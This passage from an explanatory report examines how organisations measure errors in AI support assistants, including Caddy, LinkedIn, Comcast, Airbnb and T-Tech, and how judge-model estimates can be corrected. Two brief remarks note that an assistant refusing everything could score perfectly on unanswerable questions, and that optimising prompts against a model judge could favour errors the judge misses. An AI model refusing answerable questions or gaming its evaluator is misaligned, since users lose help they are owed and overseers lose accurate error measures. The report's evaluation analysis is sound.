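The Caddy team also hoped to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review. If three experts spent an hour on an answer that advisers then used 500 times, each use would take about 22 seconds of expert time, and the answer would have been checked far more closely than a live draft is. Matching the answer to the right client is the difficult part. Tests by Hong and colleagues showed that models often accept an approved answer to a question that only resembles the customer's. The answers also go out of date, so each needs a named owner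 and an expiry date. An error in the bank would reach every adviser who asked that question, whereas supervisors who review each draft separately have many chances to notice it.

Pearson told the audience at SCVO, Scotland's membership body for charities, that the supervisor's check was "a crucial safeguard", but that the team planned to automate responses that were consistently correct. Approval rates are a poor way to choose those responses. If supervisors approve drafts on a subject without reading them closely, that subject will have a nearly perfect approval rate and look like the safest one to automate. The office would need a second review of a random sample to tell whether a high approval rate reflects reliable answers or careless approval.

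Pearson explained that Caddy complies with the accreditation rules for immigration advice because it never advises anyone directly and a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates each response. Without this check, Citizens Advice would need another way to comply.

### Caddy in late 2026

Caddy is now in regular use, but it has spread more slowly than its makers planned. In March 2025, Citizens Advice planned to introduce it nationally that year. By early September 2026, i.AI listed more than 40 local offices as users and more than 70 on a waiting list, with a goal of reaching all 250 in England and Wales. An archived copy of *Building better frontline services* from July has the same numbers, so they may be somewhat out of date. i.AI also planned pilots in government departments, but it names only Citizens Advice as a partner.

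i.AI now cites a "90% approval rating from advisers". This does not mean that approval has risen from 80% to 90%. The earlier figure came from supervisors who judged individual drafts, while the new one comes from the people who use the tool, and it may describe their opinion of Caddy as a whole. Advisers can say whether an answer was quick and clear, but they asked because they did not know what was correct.

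The review process may have changed since the pilot, when a supervisor had to review every AI-written response. i.AI now says that Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed", which suggests that some answers reach advisers without a supervisor's approval. i.AI does not explain who decides when a check is needed or by what rule, and it has not published error rates from before and after any such change.

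The Greater Manchester offices have built Sparky, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about energy at any hour and passes complex ones from vulnerable users to an adviser. According to Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025), the offices have discussed with the national organisation how Sparky could form part of a version of Caddy for clients. The nomination calls this "human-in-the-loop", the term i.AI uses for Caddy, but most of Sparky's answers would reach the client with no human check. The software would have to identify which questions are complex, and nobody would check its answer to an edge case that looked simple.

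Such a version would also break the original principle that clients always speak to a person. Citizens Advice has itself asked banks and energy companies to guarantee a "right to talk to a human", as Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reported in September 2026. Its research found that almost half the people who had to use a chatbot considered it unhelpful. Clients could still ask Sparky for an adviser, but those given a confident wrong answer would have little reason to do so.

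## How LinkedIn and Comcast measure errors before and after release

LinkedIn's support chatbot answers members and business customers directly, and staff see only the conversations it hands over. Because nobody checks its answers before customers read them, the company has to find errors by testing. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* that fewer than 0.1% of the chatbot's answers in one test contained a claim that the retrieved articles did not support. Comcast's tool advises chat staff instead, and its developers published time savings and staff ratings but no error rate. Neither company appears to have published how often a customer received a wrong answer.

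### LinkedIn's test on 100 conversations

LinkedIn's engineers test changes on invented edge cases and on past support conversations replayed without personal details. To count unsupported claims, they ran each of 100 human-checked conversations several times. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the model judge was GPT-4.1.

| Design | Answers with an unsupported claim | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
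| Plain RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Model decides when to search (ReAct method) | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Model decides when to search (OpenAI's method) | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| LinkedIn's full system | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to strict instructions that make the chatbot write from the retrieved articles instead of from its training.

The judge counted an answer as hallucinated if any factual claim in it did not come from those articles. This test catches unsupported claims but not misapplied rules, outdated rules or harmful omissions.

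The completeness score catches some omissions. It measures whether a reply addresses every part of the question, and about 12% of the full system's answers did not. But if a customer of the hardware shop asks only about a refund, a reply that leaves out free repairs could still count as complete.

LinkedIn deals with outdated rules separately. Each refresh of the knowledge base creates a dated version, and the chatbot searches only the latest one. Retired articles are left out of the new version, but an outdated article that nobody remembered to retire may be carried over. Wang and colleagues also describe a "retrieval ceiling", which means that if no article contains the answer, the instructions can stop the chatbot from inventing one but cannot supply the missing information.

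Three trained reviewers graded 100 chats with premium subscribers to check the judge. They agreed with one another 92% of the time, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs 87% of the time. The match rate fell to 67% when the judge gave only an overall score, so separate questions about support, relevance and completeness are worth asking.

However, 87% agreement doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge catches. If reviewers found five wrong answers in 100, a judge that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time and catch none. LinkedIn has not published the share of wrong answers its judge flags or the share of right ones it passes.

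LinkedIn also uses GPT-4.1's scores to improve the chatbot. Software writes many versions of the chatbot's instructions, keeps those that score best, then combines and varies them. Over several rounds, this process could favour instructions that lead to errors GPT-4.1 tends to miss. Having people or a different model grade the answers would help rule that out.

### What LinkedIn measured after release

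LinkedIn then ran a two-week experiment that randomly gave half the users the new system. The share of product and technical questions that ended without staff help rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the same share for cancellations rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right, because a member who believes a wrong answer and leaves counts as a success, as with the resolution measures in the American and Alibaba studies. The experiment measured correctness only for routing, where engineers knew the right answer. The share of conversations sent to the correct team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%.

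The company usually updates the chatbot's instructions weekly. It tests each new version on past conversations, releases it gradually and can return to the previous one. When a faulty search index would have taken hours to rebuild, engineers could redirect questions to a safe set of articles within minutes. But these safeguards only work for problems that the company measures, so a misapplied rule could go undetected.

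### Time savings and staff ratings at Comcast

Comcast built Ask Me Anything for staff who handle several customer chats at once. They previously had to open a separate search tool, find the right article and work out a reply. With the new tool, they could type a question in the chat software and get a short answer with citations. *Ask Me Anything* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that ran on GPT-3.5, so its results are weak evidence of how current assistants perform.

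The tool withheld any answer that lacked a citation. This rule blocked most replies stating that the model had found nothing, so it worked as a simple form of abstention. It could not block a wrong answer that cited a real article.

Before Comcast released its tool, annotators wrote correct answers to a random sample of real questions, using the same knowledge base as the tool. GPT-4 then compared the tool's answers with theirs. This is a better test than only checking whether the documents support an answer, because an answer that misses an exception would differ from the annotator's. Comcast published only relative changes, so the 5.9% improvement in answer quality from a new ranking model could mean a rise from 60% to 64% or from 90% to 95%.

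Hundreds of Comcast chat staff tried the tool for a month in late 2023. Chats took about 10% less time when staff used it instead of the old search, and nearly 80% of staff ratings were positive. Comcast then gave it to thousands of staff, who soon used it for two-thirds of their typed searches.

Rome and colleagues consider the time saved a good proxy for answer quality, because a poor answer would force staff to start again with the old search. That holds only if staff notice that the answer is poor, since a plausible wrong answer saves as much time as a right one.

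Ratings have the same weakness. If newcomers gave a thumbs up to 80% of both right and wrong answers, the tool would score 80% whether all of its answers were correct or only half were. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, who could not tell accurate assistants from poor ones, came close to this. Ratings are still useful for finding answers that are irrelevant, confusing or too long, because staff can recognise those problems.

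Comcast later tested the ranking model for three weeks in early 2024. The share of questions without an answer fell by 11.9%, in relative terms, and the share of positive ratings rose by 8.9%. Rome and colleagues treat the drop in unanswered questions as progress. It is progress if the extra answers are right, but the share would also fall if the model had started to guess.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a support system at Airbnb that collects more detailed feedback from staff than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Staff choose between two suggested replies, mark whether the retrieved articles were relevant and add any missing information. An expert and a language model then check this feedback for conflicts with the conversation. A new employee may not know whether an answer is right, but can still report having to ask a colleague for a step that no article mentioned.

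### The 132 support cases at Airbnb

Another Airbnb study, *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026), tested an assistant on real cases for human specialists. The assistant received the reason for contact, staff notes and the conversation so far. It wrote step-by-step guidance and copied up to 15 excerpts from the company's 2,881 articles. Ordinary software rejected any excerpt that did not match its source word for word.

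Each of the 132 test cases came with guidance that experienced staff had approved. GPT-4.1 judged whether a specialist could resolve the case as well with the assistant's guidance as with the approved guidance, and whether the specialist could reconstruct the approved guidance from the excerpts alone. The assistant's guidance passed in 131 cases, or 99.2% (95% confidence interval 95.8% to 99.9%). The excerpts were sufficient in 110, or 83.3% (76.1% to 88.7%).

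Bako and colleagues inspected the 22 cases with insufficient excerpts. In most, the assistant had found relevant articles, but the articles left out a step that experienced specialists knew. In a hypothetical case, the articles might not say that a customer whose file upload fails should email the file instead. Somebody has to write that step down, because a better search can't find it.

The 99.2% figure warrants more caution. The main text says the judge compared the guidance with the approved version, but the appendix containing the judge's instructions says the judge received no approved version. If the appendix is right, the figure shows only that the guidance was convincing enough for GPT-4.1 to pass it. Bako and colleagues also acknowledge that some guidance may have passed because it was generally reasonable, not because it fitted the case. When they used the company's existing search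 method and a simpler workflow instead, the guidance still passed in 96.2% of cases, though the excerpts were sufficient in only 59.8%.

The set probably leaves out some of the hardest cases, since every case in it needed guidance that staff had already approved. The assistant's only failure was still an edge case. The notes did not make clear which of two stages the case was at, and the assistant assumed the wrong one. Asking the specialist might have prevented the error, but it would have taken more time. The assistant already took about 90 seconds per case, compared with eight or nine seconds for the assistant in daily use.

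GPT-4.1 judged every case three times, and the majority judgement counted. Single judgements disagreed about 15% of the time. If each had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, any two would disagree in about 15% of cases (2 × 0.08 × 0.92), and a majority of three would be wrong in about 2%. But voting reduces only random mistakes. If the judge has no information about an exception for petrol machines, it will probably make the same mistake all three times.

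### How many clean answers show a low error rate

Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer with probability p, and a tester checks n independent answers. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a tester finds no errors in n randomly chosen answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n. A hundred clean answers leave room for a rate of 3%, and 500 for a rate of 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 clean answers. If she finds one error along the way, she needs about 4,700 answers in total.

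LinkedIn's 100 conversations are too few to show that the error rate for its customers is below 0.1%, even if the judge never made a mistake. Running each conversation 30 times would produce 3,000 answers but still cover only 100 different questions, which may miss questions that the chatbot gets wrong. The improvement over the simpler designs is more credible than the exact figure.

A template from arc42, a project that publishes guidance for software architects, specifies at least 500 representative questions a week. It also specifies that a weekly sample of answers should contain no unsupported claims about prices, legal terms or customer obligations. If that sample also contained 500 answers, the true rate of such claims could still be 0.6% after one clean week. Six clean weeks could be combined into a sample of 3,000 answers if the model, the documents and the mix of questions stayed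 much the same.

The template also sets a minimum of 98% for the share of factual claims that are supported. The share of answers that are fully supported can be lower. If each answer contains five claims, and each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, about one answer in ten will contain an unsupported claim (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10).

### From flagged answers to the true error rate

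Few companies can pay experts to read 3,000 answers whenever something changes, so models do most of the grading. The results depend heavily on which model is the judge. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that T-Tech built to answer customers' questions about a bank's referral bonuses. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the chatbot's answers for hallucinations or broken response rules, and GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged only 1.5% and 1.7% of the same answers. All four judges rated the final version better than an earlier one, so a judge can be useful for comparing versions even when its estimate of the error rate is far off.

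An organisation can correct the flagged rate if it knows two things about the judge. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. If the true error rate is e, then

flagged rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity),

and therefore

e = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from work on imperfect medical tests. The paper's version counts correct answers, while the one here counts errors. To use the correction, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded, and comparing the two sets of grades gives the two figures.

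*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of realistic values, measured in scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%).

Suppose a support judge did equally well and flagged 5% of answers. The true error rate would be

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.84 ≈ 2.4%.

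Out of 1,000 answers, about 24 would be wrong, and the judge would flag 21 of them. It would also flag 29 of the 976 correct ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

Even this corrected figure is uncertain. With 91 correct verdicts out of 94, the judge's real false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%. At 5% or more, false alarms alone could explain every flag. So when errors are rare, an organisation needs people to grade many right answers as well as wrong ones. Lee and colleagues propose grading a small number of each and using the results to decide which group needs more grading.

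If the human graders check only whether the passages support an answer, the corrected rate will cover only unsupported claims. Estimating how often answers are wrong for the customer requires experts to grade them on that basis and a judge with enough information to catch the same errors. A judge given the 60-day rule but not the exception cannot flag a reply that promises a refund for the petrol mower. The formula becomes unstable when the judge catches few such errors.

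Correction figures calculated for one model may be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Using the same correction figures for both models can make the worse one look better.

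Suppose the hardware shop's current assistant is wrong in 4% of answers and its replacement in 6%, but the replacement's errors are more convincing. The judge catches 87% of the current assistant's errors and only 50% of the replacement's. It also wrongly flags 3% of correct answers from each, so in total it flags 6.4% of the current assistant's answers and 5.8% of the replacement's. If the shop uses the 87% detection rate to correct both results, it estimates error rates of 4.0% and 3.4% and switches to the less accurate assistant.

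### Why a low average can hide failures on edge cases

Imagine that 2% of customers' questions are edge cases. The assistant gets 40% of those wrong and 1% of all others. Its overall error rate is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.78%.

In 10,000 questions, the assistant would give about 178 wrong answers, and 80 of them would go to the 200 customers with edge cases. A manager who sees only the overall error rate of 1.8% might reasonably approve the assistant.

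A random sample of 500 questions would show little of this, because only about ten would be edge cases, with about four errors among them. If an update raised the error rate on edge cases from 40% to 60%, total errors in the sample would rise from about 9 to 11, which could easily be chance. In a test with 200 edge cases, errors would rise from about 80 to 120.

The tester can still calculate the overall rate from such a test by weighting each group by its share of real questions. That share should come from the assistant's records. Experienced staff answer routine questions from memory, so edge cases may make up more of what they ask the assistant than of what customers ask them.

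### A test routine for the hardware shop

The shop could start with 200 edge cases and 300 ordinary questions. Useful sources include exceptions in its articles, recent rule changes, complaints, and questions on which supervisors rejected the assistant's draft. T-Tech built its main test from 500 conversations that an older chatbot had failed to finish, which made the set harder than everyday traffic. Real questions are better than questions written from the articles, which tend to use the articles' wording and be answerable from them. At Home Depot, Veturi and colleagues used 3,000 questions from past conversations and another 4,785 that a language model generated from the knowledge base.

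Experts should write the correct answers before they see the assistant's. At 20 minutes each, 200 edge cases would take about 67 hours. A second expert should independently answer a sample of these cases, because a question that experts disagree on is a poor test of software. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), which covers five deployed support systems, also includes agreement between graders in its method.

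Experts also need to note where each fact comes from. When T-Tech checked 8,680 factual claims in replies from its own staff, about a quarter lacked full support in the documents and records available to the chatbot. A manual review suggested that staff errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected. About half of the unsupported claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. If the shop's assistant fails because it lacks the purchase date, it needs access to the order record rather than another article.

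Small changes to the same question can show whether the assistant uses the facts that decide the answer:

| The customer's question | What a correct answer contains |
|---|---|
| A petrol mower, bought six weeks ago, won't start. Can I have a refund? | No refund, because the limit is 14 days, but a free repair by the manufacturer |
| The same question about an electric mower | A refund, because the limit is 60 days |
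| The same question about "a mower" | A question about whether it runs on petrol |
| A petrol mower, bought ten days ago, won't start. Can I have a refund? | A refund, because the customer is within 14 days |
| Will you collect my faulty mower? | No promise, because no article mentions collection, and a referral to a supervisor |

An assistant that always quotes the 60-day rule would answer the electric mower question correctly, so the shop should count the group as passed only if every answer is correct.

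The last question has no answer in the documents, and the set needs many more like it. Comcast's researchers kept such questions in a small set from their search records and labelled them as unanswerable. Home Depot used 3,660 unrelated questions from a public dataset, but a history question is easier to recognise as unanswerable than a refund question that the articles almost answer. The shop can make its own unanswerable questions by removing an article from a test copy of the knowledge base and asking a question which that article answered. It should also count how often the assistant declines questions it could have answered, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

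The shop should run the set again whenever a rule, an article, the search settings or the model changes. When a refund period changes, an expert first has to update the expected answers, or the test will count answers based on the old period as correct. Testers should then compare the results question by question. A new version that fixes eight answers and breaks eight others has the same score as the old one, but the eight new errors could be about deadlines.

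A test becomes less reliable with repeated use because developers gradually adjust the assistant to its questions. Stoianov and colleagues therefore tested their final chatbot on 500 new conversations from two weeks later, none from customers in the training data or the first test. The judge flagged 7.1% of the answers, compared with 8.6% in the original test. The shop could similarly hide 100 test questions from its developers and replace some every few months.

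After release, experts should review a random sample of live answers, plus extra edge cases. At T-Tech, professional quality assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), below the company's limit of 5%. They found at least one error of any severity in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed, so the rate a company reports depends heavily on which errors it counts.

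T-Tech's chatbot writes to customers directly, but at the hardware shop a staff member answers the customer with the help of the assistant's draft. Reviewers there need to see both the draft and her reply to tell whether she corrected a wrong draft or gave a wrong answer despite a correct one. In the second case, a more accurate assistant may not help. Planted errors can show how well supervisors catch mistakes, but reviewers need to check real conversations to find out what customers were told.

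When the shop finds an error, it should also search for other customers who received it. LinkedIn, Comcast, Airbnb and T-Tech do not describe this step in their papers. arc42's template calls for the system to store the instructions, retrieved sources, answer, citations, model version and search settings for every answer in the review sample. To trace customers, the shop would have to keep these for all answers, along with the order number and the message that staff sent. For phone calls, it would also need a recording or a note of the advice.

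Suppose the shop finds that its old article, with the 90-day refund period, stayed in the knowledge base for three weeks after the rule changed. It can list every answer that drew on the article and check which ones staff passed on. The missed exception is harder to trace, because every answer about refunds may cite "Returns and refunds" correctly. The shop would have to compare those answers with its order records to find the customers who had bought petrol machines.

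An expert should confirm each case before anyone contacts the customer. The shop then has to decide whether to honour what its staff promised. It should call customers first if the error could make them miss a deadline or give up something they are owed. If staff told the mower's owner only that her refund period had passed, she may already have paid for a repair that the manufacturer would have done free.
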